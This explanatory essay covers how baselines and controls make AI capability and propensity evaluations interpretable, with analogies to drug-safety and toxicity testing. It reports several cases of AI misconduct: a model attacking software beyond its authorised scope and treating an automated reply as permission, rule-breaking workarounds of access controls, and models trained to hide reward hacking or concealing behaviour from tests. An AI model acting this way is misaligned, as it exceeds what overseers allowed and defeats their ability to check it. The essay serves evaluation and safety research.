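# Baselines and reference models for interpreting AI capability and safety evaluations

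## What does an evaluation score mean without a comparison?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. Evaluators give the model a set of questions or tasks, score each response by a stated rule, and combine the scores into a number, such as the share of questions it answered correctly or the share of runs in which it broke an instruction. Developers and outside bodies, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), run these tests before a model is released. The results influence whether the developer releases the model and with what protections.

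An evaluation score means little on its own. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, gives the example of a model that scores 60% on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items. Readers can't tell from that score alone how much danger the model poses in the world. They need to compare it with something, such as human experts' score on the same items, an older model's score, or a threshold set in advance. The result or state of affairs used for comparison is called the baseline.

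### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Evaluators test for both capabilities and propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a subject can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A model can have one without the other. For example, a model may know how to instruct somebody to develop a bioweapon but refrain from doing so (*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, 2026).

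*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a stricter definition from philosophy, under which a system has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model that fails may therefore lack the skill, or it may have the skill but not have used it, because the instructions were unclear, a tool was broken or the model refused. To reduce this ambiguity, capability evaluators work on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, more tools, more time or repeated attempts. Propensity evaluators usually want to know how a model behaves without this effort, and they measure how often a behavior occurs in one kind of situation. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that the field has so far mostly measured capabilities.

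AISI published a capability test and a propensity test of OpenAI models in the last months of 2026. For the capability test, it built Zero Energy, a simulation of a well-defended company network, and told the models to take administrative control of the research section. The newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The propensity test, also a simulation, gave the models a security exercise with limits on what they were allowed to attack. GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside those limits in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the still older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

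### Twelve runs in a hundred

In a hypothetical case, a company's new model works as a software engineer. Evaluators ask it to repair a fault in a copy of the company's system and tell it not to work around the access controls. They run the job 100 times because the model's behaviour varies, and it works around the controls in 12 runs.

The evaluators got that 12 by using a harness and a judge model. The harness is the software, tools, prompts and limits through which they run the model under test. Here it includes the copied system, the wording of the job, the commands available to the model and the time limit. The judge model is another AI model that reads the record of each run and marks whether the tested model broke the rule. The evaluators use it because a workaround can take many forms, so they cannot search for just one command. A flaw in the harness or the judge can raise or lower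 the count even if the tested model doesn't change.

Suppose the evaluators give the company's previous model the same job, and it breaks the rule in 11 runs. The previous model is now a reference model, which is a model they test under the same conditions as the model of interest so that they can compare the results. Two batches of 100 runs from the same model would often differ by more than one such run, so the evaluators have no grounds to say that the new model behaves worse. They also can't call it safe, because both models may break the rule far too often.

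If the previous model had broken the rule in only 2 runs, the new model's 12 would be bad news. Chance rarely produces a gap that wide, so the evaluators would look for what changed. The new model may be more willing to break rules, or it may just be more skilled. The older model may have tried to get around the access controls as often but failed, and the judge may have counted only successful workarounds. AISI's zero for GPT-5.5 is ambiguous in the same way because it counts completed attacks, and a model may complete none because it lacks the skill or because it refrains.

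Now suppose the evaluators run a harmless control model that has no command that could affect the access controls. It also scores 12. This model is a negative control, a case known to lack the trait being tested. The test should score it at zero or at chance, so its 12 must come entirely from false alarms. Perhaps the judge flags ordinary permissions checks as workarounds. The tested model's 12 may also be all false alarms, or it may include some real violations. The evaluators will have to read the flagged runs to find out.

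Finally, suppose engineers train a copy of the model to misbehave and see it work around access controls on most other jobs they give it. This copy is a positive control, a case known to have the trait the test should detect. If it scores only 13, the test has mostly missed the trait, either because the job offers few openings for a workaround or because the judge overlooks most workarounds. Even a score of 1 or 2 on such a test should therefore not reassure anyone. The tested model's 12 might also look worse than it did before, because it is only one below the score of a model known to misbehave.

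Whether it does look worse depends on the negative control, and for that reason evaluators want both. (Pharmacologists and toxicologists run both as a matter of routine.)

| Negative control | Positive control | What follows for the tested model's 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | The model does break the rule, though far less often than the trained offender |
| 0 | 13 | The test misses most violations, and the model scores about as high as the trained offender |
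| 12 | 90 | The test detects frequent misbehaviour, and the model scores no higher than the false-alarm level |
| 12 | 13 | The test barely separates harmless from harmful, so the 12 supports no conclusion |

### The basic contrast

The comparison with a reference model comes down to a subtraction:

difference = score of the tested model − score of the reference model, under the same conditions

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference between two tested models, T₁ and T₂, as Score(T₁) − Score(T₂). For a hypothetical model that scores 12, the difference is 1 point against a predecessor that scored 11 and 10 points against one that scored 2.

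Subtracting one score from the other removes errors that both share. If the judge wrongly flags 5 runs in each batch, the true counts behind 12 and 11 are 7 and 6, and the difference is still 1. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses this to compare a model before and after a change. The judge's biases cancel if they are the same both times, though the comparison would miss a change that falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. Errors that favour one model do not cancel. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders recognise models of their own family and score them more favourably, which could bias any comparison between rival developers' models.

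Testing models under the same conditions requires holding many things fixed. Gautam and colleagues fix the test scenarios, scoring rubric, judge, sampling settings (which govern how much a model's answers vary), number of reruns, and auditor (an AI model that plays the user and probes the model under test). They argue that changing any of these creates a new instrument whose scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. An evaluator of agents would also fix the tools, the elicitation, the limits on time and computing, and whether the developer's safeguards were on.

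Differences in how an evaluation is run can have large effects on its results. AISI found that raising an agent's compute limit changes both its measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. The choice of judge matters too. The smallest judge that Gautam and colleagues tried gave a passing or low-severity mark to 44% of the serious failures that their strongest judge had flagged. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, he could not distinguish the two on questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would accept more access than its task needs. With reasoning switched off in both, the harmfully trained model gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than the copy. Kaplan's readings of one unmodified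 model also varied by up to about 3 points from one server instance to another.

Models tested under identical settings can still be treated differently. In AISI's propensity test, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and the harness automatically replied that it should use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that the model sometimes took this as approval, and that the two older models never asked. All three ran in the same harness, but only GPT-6 Astra received the reply, which may account for part of the 22.9-point gap between it and GPT-5.6 Sol.

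A difference between two models also depends on the test used to measure it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares the same two models and reports the opposite result. On OpenAI's own evaluations, GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. Both findings can be true, because a model may behave better in ordinary coding work and worse in a security exercise that gives it the opportunity to attack. Readers therefore need to know which situations a claim like "better aligned than its predecessor" covers.

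### Three questions that need three comparators

Arguments about an evaluation often go wrong because one person is asking whether the test works, another whether the model differs from its predecessor, and a third whether the risk is acceptable.

Controls can show whether a test detects the difference it is meant to measure. Gautam and colleagues copied ordinary safety-trained models, removed the refusal behaviour from the copies, and ran both versions through the same Norwegian-language scenarios. In the set-ups they considered reliable, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model had a safer score than a randomly chosen run of the altered copy with a probability between 0.89 and 1.00, where 0.5 would be chance. So their test responds to a real difference in safety, though they note that this does not prove that a model with a good score is safe in Norwegian public services. *The Singapore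 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states more broadly that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

Showing that one model differs from another requires a reference model tested under the same conditions. The Zero Energy result is about as clear as such comparisons get. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that ran to completion, the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. A configuration error had placed the Astra models further inside the network than AISI intended. This weakens any claim about breaking in from outside, but the gap between the old and new models stands if GPT-5.6 Sol started from the same position. The success rate can't distinguish the two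 Astra models because both reached the maximum, but they differed in cost. By AISI's figures, the median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Judging whether the level of risk is acceptable requires a different kind of baseline, which another model's score cannot provide. In the earlier example of 12 workarounds in 100 jobs, suppose that the controls score 0 and 90 and the predecessor scores 11. The test works, and the new model is no worse than the old one. But a customer who gives the model 1,000 such jobs a day could still expect about 120 workarounds, if the test resembles the work. To judge that figure, the customer needs to know what harm a workaround does, how many workarounds monitoring would stop, and how often human engineers did the same before the model was introduced. Some decision-makers would count only the marginal risk, which is the risk the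 model adds to a stated baseline, while others would count the total.

OpenAI's overview compares GPT-6 Astra with both a predecessor and a fixed level. It calls the model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and announces that Astra has reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI strengthened its protections because the model reached that threshold. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state, preferably before running the test, which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and to explain separately how the scores led to their conclusion about risk. Even with a perfect score, much of that reasoning remains to be done. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, Help Net Security reports.

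McCaslin and colleagues also warn of a "ratcheting" effect when developers compare their models only with other models. In the invented case, the rate of forbidden actions could rise by one in 100 with each release, from 2 in 100 to 12 in 100 over ten releases, and chance could explain each increase.

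## How do pharmacology and toxicology make test results interpretable?

When a test finds no harm, the harm may be absent or the test may have missed it. Drug regulators have dealt with this ambiguity for decades because they often have to judge medicines on studies that found no harm. They and toxicologists developed many of the controls and calibration methods that AI evaluators now borrow.

### Trials that find no difference

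Regulators and drug companies write common guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its guideline E10, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 2001, covers how to choose control groups in clinical trials. E10 defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. More generally, a study has assay sensitivity when it could detect an effect of the relevant size if one existed.

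A trial that finds a difference between a drug and a placebo has shown that it can detect one, but a trial that finds no difference has not. Suppose researchers give a new antidepressant to half their patients and a placebo to the rest, and both groups improve by 8 points on a depression scale. The drug may be useless, or the trial may have been unable to detect its effect. Patients on placebo often improve substantially in such trials, and E10 lists depression among the conditions in which even drugs known to work do not reliably beat a placebo.

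A third group, which takes an established antidepressant, would show whether the trial can distinguish a working drug from a placebo. If that group improves by 12 points, the trial can do so, and the new drug's 8-point improvement is evidence against the drug. If the group on the established drug also improves by only 8 points, the trial has failed, and its results don't show whether the new drug works.

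Under E10, researchers who can't include all three groups can still infer assay sensitivity if similar trials regularly detected such effects in the past and they ran the new trial to the same standard. A new trial can easily fall short of that standard. Patients may skip their pills, take other medicines, recover on their own or turn out never to have had the disease. An assessor who knows that every patient is on an active drug may be inclined to read blood pressures as normal.

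These failings mostly shrink the difference between groups. A company that wants to show that its drug beats a placebo therefore has a strong incentive to prevent them, while a company that hopes to find no difference has a much weaker one. The second company still has some incentive, because errors that merely add noise make it harder to rule a difference out. AI developers who test their own models for dangerous behaviour are in the second company's position, since a broken tool in the harness can produce a reassuringly low score.

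E10 applies the same reasoning to side effects. If a side effect is equally common among patients on a drug and patients on a placebo, this is evidence that the drug doesn't cause it only if the study would have detected it otherwise. Such a study should therefore ordinarily include a positive control, which here is a treatment that does cause the side effect. EFSPI (2024), the European federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, calls the guideline mostly disappointing and too vague on issues including how to interpret assay sensitivity.

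### The thorough QT study

Regulators have developed the idea most fully for one side effect of drugs on the heart, a longer QT interval. After each beat, the heart's lower chambers have to recover electrically before they can contract again. The QT interval is the time on an electrocardiogram (ECG) from the start of their activation to the end of their recovery. A marked lengthening can set off torsade de pointes, an abnormal rhythm that sometimes leads to sudden death. Several drugs have been taken off the market for this reason.

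Torsade is too rare to count in a trial of ordinary size, so researchers measure the QT interval instead. ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), known as E14, says that the interval is an imperfect marker of the danger but that most new drugs should go through a dedicated "thorough QT study". A healthy adult's QTc, the interval corrected for heart rate, is roughly 400 milliseconds (ms), and regulators become concerned when a drug lengthens the average by only around 5 ms. Posture, meals, activity and the time of day also change QTc.

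In the study, researchers randomly assign healthy volunteers to treatments. *Cardiac Safety Investigations* (2015) lists the usual four: the new drug at its proposed dose, the new drug at a higher dose, a placebo, and a positive control. The positive control is usually moxifloxacin, an antibiotic known to lengthen the interval slightly. In one version of the design, each volunteer takes all four treatments in turn, so researchers can compare the same person's results across treatments.

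Next, the researchers record ECGs at fixed times before and after each dose. At each time, they often record about three within a few minutes and average them. A few skilled readers measure the intervals without knowing whose ECG it is, when it was recorded or which treatment the person took.

At each time point, the researchers then subtract the average QTc on placebo from the average on the drug, adjusting for the readings before treatment, and take the largest difference. Because this estimate is uncertain, they calculate the upper bound of its one-sided 95% confidence interval. The study counts as negative if this bound is below 10 ms. ICH chose that figure to give reasonable assurance that the true average effect is no more than about 5 ms, because drugs with effects that small do not appear to cause torsade. Darpo (2010), in *The thorough QT/QTc study*, notes that researchers plan the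 study stringently for this purpose. In practice, this means measuring enough people, often enough, to exclude an effect of 10 ms.

Finally, they check whether the study detected the effect of moxifloxacin, which is known to lengthen the interval. Suppose the new drug's largest difference is 3 ms, with an upper bound of 7. If moxifloxacin lengthened the interval by 11 ms, with a lower bound of 8, the new drug's result is clean. But if moxifloxacin's difference was 2 ms, with a lower bound of −1, the study failed to detect a known effect, and the new drug's 3 ms could be an underestimate too.

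FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026), the newest guidance, sets two conditions for the positive control. The lower bound on its effect must be above 0 ms, which shows that the study can detect some QT lengthening. The study must also be able to detect a lengthening of about 5 ms. A strong control may not show this, because a study that easily detects a 15 ms lengthening may still miss one of 5 ms. Researchers can check whether they also detected the control's effect at hours when it was weaker, or choose a control whose effect is close to 5 ms and precisely known. Either way, the size and timing of the effect should resemble what the control usually produces. An unusually small effect suggests that the study underestimates lengthening in general.

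The positive control can also show whether new equipment works. The FDA notes that continuous ECG recorders largely replaced older machines in these studies without formal validation, because researchers had seen how they performed with a positive control.

After a positive result, the company must monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials, where researchers can study the risk itself. The positive result does not show that the drug is dangerous.

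### When the positive control can be left out

Since 2015, ICH guidance has let companies omit the positive control in some cases if they use a different analysis. Researchers measure the drug's concentration in the blood alongside the ECGs and use data from all doses to estimate how QTc changes with concentration. The upper bound of the estimated change must still be below 10 ms at the highest concentration patients are likely to reach.

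Under the FDA's 2026 text, a company can omit the positive control if it has data at a high enough multiple of the "high clinical exposure", commonly twice. This exposure is the peak concentration that patients on the maximum dose reach when the factor that raises it most, such as a failing organ or an interacting medicine, is also present. The omission seems to be allowed because a worrying effect would be easier to see at double the concentration, so testing the drug at a high dose partly replaces the positive control. A company that reached the high clinical exposure but had good reason not to go further, such as safety, may instead rely on laboratory and animal studies that show a low risk.

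Without such studies, a missing positive control weakens the conclusion, and the FDA describes a "reluctance to conclude a lack of an effect." If the upper bound on the effect is below 10 ms, the FDA accepts only that the true average effect is unlikely to be as large as 20 ms. With a working positive control, the same bound would support a limit of about 5 ms instead.

### Controls in the Ames test

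The Ames test is a common first check for whether a chemical causes mutations. It uses bacteria with a known defect that stops them from making an amino acid they need to grow. A chemical that causes mutations will, by chance, repair the defect in a few of them. Those bacteria multiply into visible colonies, which laboratory staff count. OECD's *Test No. 471: Bacterial Reverse Mutation Test* (2020), the international guideline for the test, covers mutations that substitute, add or delete one or a few DNA base pairs. Under the guideline, laboratories should use at least five strains of bacteria and at least five concentrations of the chemical.

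Laboratories should also run the bacterial mutation test with and without added enzymes, usually from rat liver. Some chemicals become mutagenic only after an animal's body has processed them, and bacteria lack the enzymes to do this.

The negative control is a set of plates that receive only the liquid used to dissolve the test chemical. Colonies still grow on these plates because a few bacteria repair their defect spontaneously, so the chemical has to produce more colonies than this background count.

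The test needs more than one positive control because each strain responds to particular kinds of mutation. J. J. Keller's *The salmonella typhimurium reverse mutation assay* reproduces a US rule that suggests sodium azide for the strains TA 1535 and TA 100, 2-nitrofluorene for TA 98 and 9-aminoacridine for TA 1537. The rule also requires a positive control for the enzymes. A sensible choice is a chemical that damages the bacteria's DNA only after the enzymes have altered it. If that chemical produces no extra colonies while the others do, the staff know that the enzymes have failed and the bacteria are fine.

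Suppose the untreated plates of one strain average 25 colonies and the plates with the test chemical average 27. If the plates with sodium azide, a known mutagen, average 400, the chemical has probably passed on that strain. If they average 30, the bacteria aren't responding to the mutagen, and the laboratory has to repeat the run.

Other laboratory tests similarly use different positive controls for different outcomes. The National Academies' *Building Confidence in New Evidence Streams for Human Health Risk Assessment* (2023), a report for the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes a test of drugs on human heart cells grown in a dish. The test's positive controls include sotalol, isoproterenol and propranolol, so that each possible outcome, such as a delayed electrical recovery or a faster or slower beat, has a drug known to cause it.

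Even a full set of positive controls shows only that a test works for the kinds of chemical in the set. Standard Ames tests reportedly detect some nitrosamines, a family of impurities found in medicines, less well than other mutagens, so a test could miss a nitrosamine even if all its usual positive controls worked. Scantox, a contract laboratory, says the FDA recommends retesting nitrosamines under enhanced conditions when the standard result is negative. In its version of the enhanced test, Scantox raised the share of liver extract to 30%, used hamster as well as rat liver, and added two nitrosamines as positive controls.

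Controls also can't establish whether a result in bacteria applies to people. FDA's *Bacterial Reverse Mutation Test* notes that bacteria differ from mammalian cells in how they take up chemicals, process them and repair DNA, so the test gives no direct information about how potent a mutagen or carcinogen a substance is in mammals. Scientists also have to agree on what counts as a true positive, but the National Academies report describes considerable disagreement over the quality, and even the existence, of "gold standards" for judging new toxicity tests.

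### How far apart the controls should be

If positive controls average 80 and negative controls average 10, a test seems to separate them well. Whether it does depends on how much individual readings vary. Drug companies care about this because they screen many thousands of compounds and often measure each one only once. Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg proposed a summary for such screens in 1999, the Z-prime factor:

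Z′ = 1 − 3(SDp + SDn) / |Mp − Mn|

Mp and Mn are the means of the positive and negative controls, and SDp and SDn are their standard deviations, which measure how widely the readings spread around each mean. Suppose the positive controls have a standard deviation of 5 and the negative controls one of 4:

Z′ = 1 − 3(5 + 4) / |80 − 10| = 1 − 27/70 ≈ 0.61

If the readings follow a bell curve, nearly all of them fall within three standard deviations of their mean. Nearly all positive readings will then be above 80 − 15 = 65, and nearly all negative readings below 10 + 12 = 22. The gap between 22 and 65 is 43 points wide, about 61% of the 70 points between the means. Z′ is this fraction. It would be 1 if the readings did not vary, and it falls to 0 when the two ranges touch. Screeners conventionally regard 0.5 or more as excellent.

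With the same means but standard deviations of 12 in both groups, Z′ would be 1 − 72/70, or about −0.03, and a reading midway between the means could come from either group.

A high Z′ can also come from an unrealistically strong positive control, the problem the FDA raises about the QT study. If the compounds of interest typically score 40 and vary as much as the positive controls, replacing 80 with 40 gives 1 − 27/30 = 0.1. The laboratory would still report 0.61, although a single reading could barely separate those compounds from inactive ones.

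### Dose, potency and international units

So far a control has been something that either has the effect or lacks it. Pharmacologists usually want to know how the effect changes with the dose. A typical drug does little at low doses, more as the dose rises, and then no more once the effect has reached its maximum. One of the simplest equations for this is

E = Emax × D / (D + EC50)

where E is the effect, D the dose, Emax the maximum effect and EC50 the dose that produces half of it. A dose of one third of the EC50 produces a quarter of the maximum. On a logarithmic scale of dose, the curve has the shape of a stretched S.

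Comparing two drugs at one dose each can mislead. E10 warns that a drug may look less effective only because researchers gave too little of it, or less tolerable only because they gave too much. Comparing whole dose-response curves avoids this problem. The relative potency of two preparations is the ratio of the doses that produce the same effect, so a preparation that needs half the dose is twice as potent.

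For vaccines, hormones and other biological medicines, even the dose is hard to state. Weight is a poor guide because two batches of the same weight can differ in activity. Defining a unit by its effect on an animal isn't much better. The first makers of insulin defined their unit as the amount that lowered a fasting rabbit's blood sugar to a set level, but rabbits differ from one another and from day to day.

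Pharmacologists use reference standards to account for variation in the sensitivity of the animals or cells they test substances on. They prepare a large batch of the substance, seal equal portions in glass ampoules and store them so that they keep their activity. The World Health Organization then assigns each ampoule a number of international units (IU). An international unit is a fixed fraction of the ampoule's contents, so units of different hormones aren't comparable. To measure the strength of its own batch, a laboratory tests it side by side with the standard. If the animals or cells are unusually sensitive that day, they respond more strongly to both, so the comparison still holds.

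Suppose a standard solution contains 10 IU per millilitre. The standard produces half the maximum response when diluted 50 times, and a new batch produces the same response when diluted 80 times. The new batch's relative potency is 80/50 = 1.6, so it contains 1.6 × 10 = 16 IU per millilitre.

This calculation used one point on each curve, the half-maximum. The result is meaningful only if other points give the same ratio. By the equation above, the standard should produce a quarter of the maximum response when diluted 150 times. If the batch contains the same active substance at 1.6 times the strength, it will produce that response when diluted 240 times, and 240/150 is again 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, the batch's curve is then the standard's curve shifted sideways by log 1.6, so the two curves are parallel.

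If the batch instead produces the quarter response when diluted only 180 times, the ratio there is 1.2, and the laboratory would report 16 or 12 IU per millilitre depending on which response it used. No single number describes the batch's potency, because the batch does not behave like a stronger solution of the standard. It may contain a second active substance or something that interferes with the test. Laboratories therefore check that the curves are parallel before they calculate a ratio. The standard must also behave in different tests the way ordinary samples do, a related requirement that metrologists call commutability.

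### Concurrent, historical and virtual controls

All of these methods use concurrent controls, which researchers run at the same time and under the same conditions as the thing they are testing. Historical controls from earlier studies are cheaper, but under E10 they are usable in clinical trials only in unusual circumstances, because researchers can seldom be sure that the earlier patients were comparable. The guideline is just as strict about studies that compare patients only with their own condition before treatment. These have no internal control, since the patients might have changed without the treatment.

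Repeating an animal test often gives a different result. Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies*, collected 27 publications relevant to the consistency of standard animal tests. Repeat tests rarely agreed more than 75% of the time. In one analysis of the classic rabbit test for eye irritation, a chemical classed as a mild irritant had only a 16% chance of getting that class again, while a chemical classed as harmless had a 94% chance. Two tests for hormonal effects, which can only come out positive or negative, agreed 72% and 74% of the time when repeated, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

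In studies that dose animals repeatedly, the lowest dose to cause an effect also varied, typically by a factor of about three in either direction. *New approach methodologies in human regulatory toxicology* describes such values as varying by up to tenfold.

In studies of how chemicals affect the developing brain, the standard deviation of untreated animals' movement ranged from 20% to 140% of the mean, depending on the laboratory, the conditions and the animals' age. One laboratory could therefore miss a difference that another would detect. Positive controls would show what each laboratory can detect, but an earlier review that Karmaus and colleagues cite found usable positive-control data from only 3 of 16 laboratories.

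Some of this variation comes from deliberate differences in method, since the guidelines let laboratories choose, for example, the strain of animal. Karmaus and colleagues mostly pooled studies regardless of such differences, so their figures probably overstate how much results would vary if a study were repeated exactly. The National Academies committee had also reviewed papers of this type and rated the methods of most of them very low. The papers used readily available data, without a systematic search or a check for bias, and the committee did not think their results could be generalised.

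An example from the committee's workshops nevertheless shows why concurrent controls help. The measured weight of an adrenal gland depends on how thoroughly the experimenter cleans the tissue around it. If the same person cleans the glands of treated and untreated animals, their cleaning habits affect both groups alike and don't bias the comparison. If the untreated animals come from another person's study five years earlier, a difference in cleaning can look like an effect of the chemical. Workshop participants added that results from positive controls also vary between laboratories, and within one laboratory over time.

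Historical data still have two good uses. The first is to check the concurrent controls, which are often few and may be unusual by chance. Lhasa Limited (2023), which keeps a database of toxicity results, notes that the OECD guideline calls for Ames laboratories to report their historical negative-control data alongside the current data as part of deciding whether a test is acceptable. If untreated plates that normally grow 20 to 30 colonies grow 60, something has gone wrong, and comparing treated plates with only those controls could hide a real mutagen.

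Historical control data are also used for events too rare for any single study to measure. A US rule for a test of inherited mutations in animals, which CustomsMobile reproduces, cites a historical record of one spontaneous mutation in 1,200,000 genetic sites examined. The rule still requires concurrent controls in every experiment. A laboratory new to the test must also examine about 5,000 offspring of untreated animals and at least 1,200 offspring of animals given the mutagen ethylnitrosourea as a positive control. These controls show whether the laboratory's staff can detect mutations without reporting false ones.

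Virtual control groups replace a new study's untreated animals with records of untreated animals from past studies, matched by strain, sex, age and similar features. In a common design with one control group and three dose groups of equal size, this would reduce the number of animals by a quarter. However, researchers can match only on recorded features, and few databases are likely to record how carefully a technician cleaned the adrenal glands. Keeping a small concurrent control group gives some protection, because a mismatch between it and the virtual group would be a sign that conditions have changed.

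### What these methods assume

Comparing a sample with a standard works only if the standard stays the same. Suppose the hormone standard in the earlier example loses a tenth of its activity in storage, so that a solution labelled 10 IU per millilitre contains only 9. It now produces the half-maximum response when diluted 45 times instead of 50. The new batch, which hasn't changed, appears to contain 80/45 × 10, or about 17.8 IU per millilitre instead of 16. The laboratory can't detect this error from the comparison alone and needs fresh ampoules, an older record or a second standard.

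Researchers also have to know the dose. They can weigh what they put into a tablet, but patients forget tablets, and bodies absorb and break down drugs at different rates. This is one reason why ICH encourages researchers to measure drug concentrations in the blood around the time of each ECG. (Researchers who treat the share of harmful answers in an AI model's training data as a dose know what they fed in, much as a pharmacist knows what is in the tablet.)

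The last assumption is that the subject does not respond to the test in a way that distorts the result. This isn't a concern with the bacteria in an Ames test, but people know that they are in a trial, and E10 lists their expectations and the effect of taking part among the influences on the result. A placebo group controls for these influences. Everybody knows about the trial but nobody knows who is taking what, so the influences should be about equal in all groups and cancel out. In the QT study, the choice of measurement gives further protection, because volunteers can't easily change the interval at will. The FDA even allows volunteers to know which treatment is the positive control, provided that the people who read the ECGs don't.

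If volunteers could shorten their own QT interval whenever an ECG was running, and wanted the new drug to pass, the drug's effect would not appear in the recordings. The moxifloxacin results would still look normal, because the volunteers would have no reason to hide that effect, and the researchers would conclude that their study had worked. An AI model can read the test it is taking, so a positive control can mislead evaluators in the same way if the control model shows its bad behaviour openly while the tested model conceals it.

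## How can evaluators check that a test would detect the behaviour it looks for?

An AI evaluation that finds no dangerous skill or hidden goal is reassuring only if it would have found one that was there, a property called assay sensitivity. Evaluators can check this as drug researchers do, by running the test on cases whose answer they already know. Negative controls are the easier kind to make, since an evaluator can usually withhold something from an ordinary model, such as the question, the picture or the ability to act.

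### Scores that take no ability

A model that guesses at random will score about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and about 10% on one with ten. Part of any score above that level may not reflect knowledge, because a model can learn to pick correct options without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to do this, then tested it on items that were not in its training data. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test covering many subjects, and 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has only two options per question.

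The options give the answer away because correct ones differ from incorrect ones in ways that a model can learn. MMLU-Pro extends an older four-option test, MMLU, with more wrong options written by a language model. This lowered the score from guessing from 25% to 10%, but the score without the question rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. Deliberately correcting a benchmark can also fail to fix the problem. Models that are simply given the options without the question do worse on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of the HellaSwag benchmark, than on HellaSwag itself. But the model that Chandak and colleagues trained did better on GoldenSwag, scoring 93% compared with 87% on the original.

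An ordinary model that scores 41% on MMLU-Pro may still know some of the material. Chandak and colleagues trained their model to exploit the answer options, and before that training it scored only 23% from the options alone. A model that sees the question may also ignore the clues in the options. But without further evidence, an evaluator can't attribute the first 41 points of a score to knowledge of the subject.

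*MIRAGE* (2026) reports a similar check on tests of visual understanding. Four frontier models answered questions from six widely used benchmarks without seeing the images, and their accuracy was on average 70–80% of what it was with the images. This figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with medical benchmarks near the top. A high score on one of these medical benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

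For agents, which carry out tasks with tools, the natural negative control is an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried one on τ-bench, where agents handle customers' requests by looking up and changing records. The do-nothing agent succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35%.

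The flaw was in how the benchmark scored impossible requests. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and a competent agent will refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that returns empty responses also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes these tasks without having read the rules. The GPT-4o agent's lower score means it failed some tasks it would have passed by doing nothing.

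The size of this problem depends on the mix of tasks. In the retail part of the same benchmark, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run satisfied only 5 of 115 tasks. The paper also tested the scorer without running any model, at almost no cost. As a small positive control, the researchers replayed a recorded run that had passed, and it passed again. As two small negative controls, they tested the same run with one of its database changes corrupted and a run with a wrong answer, and both failed.

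Zhu and colleagues recommend a related positive control, an automatic solver that proves each task is possible by completing it. They assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found seven whose scoring could misjudge whether an agent had succeeded. On one of the ten, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any task.

An agent that does nothing gets a perfect score on a safety test because it breaks no rules. Evaluators should therefore report both how often a model broke the rules and how often it finished the permitted task.

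### Models trained to have the trait

A positive control for a skill is often easy to find, since a person or a stronger model may already have the skill. A positive control for a hidden goal is harder to find. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that researchers lack real examples of what they may care about most, a highly capable model with bad aims. They therefore use substitutes called model organisms, which are AI models deliberately trained to have a known trait.

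Researchers can plant a trait in a model by training it on conversations that demonstrate the trait, or on invented documents that describe the model as having it. They can also instruct the model to show the trait, record its responses, and train it to respond that way without the instruction.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues describe a blind auditing game that used a model organism. They gave the model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means earning high marks from the training process in ways its developers did not intend, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model with a range of tools, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

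A team is unlikely to name a specific objective by luck, so three successes here are stronger evidence than three correct answers to a yes-or-no question. But the game included no clean model, so it can't show how often the same teams would have reported a hidden objective that wasn't there.

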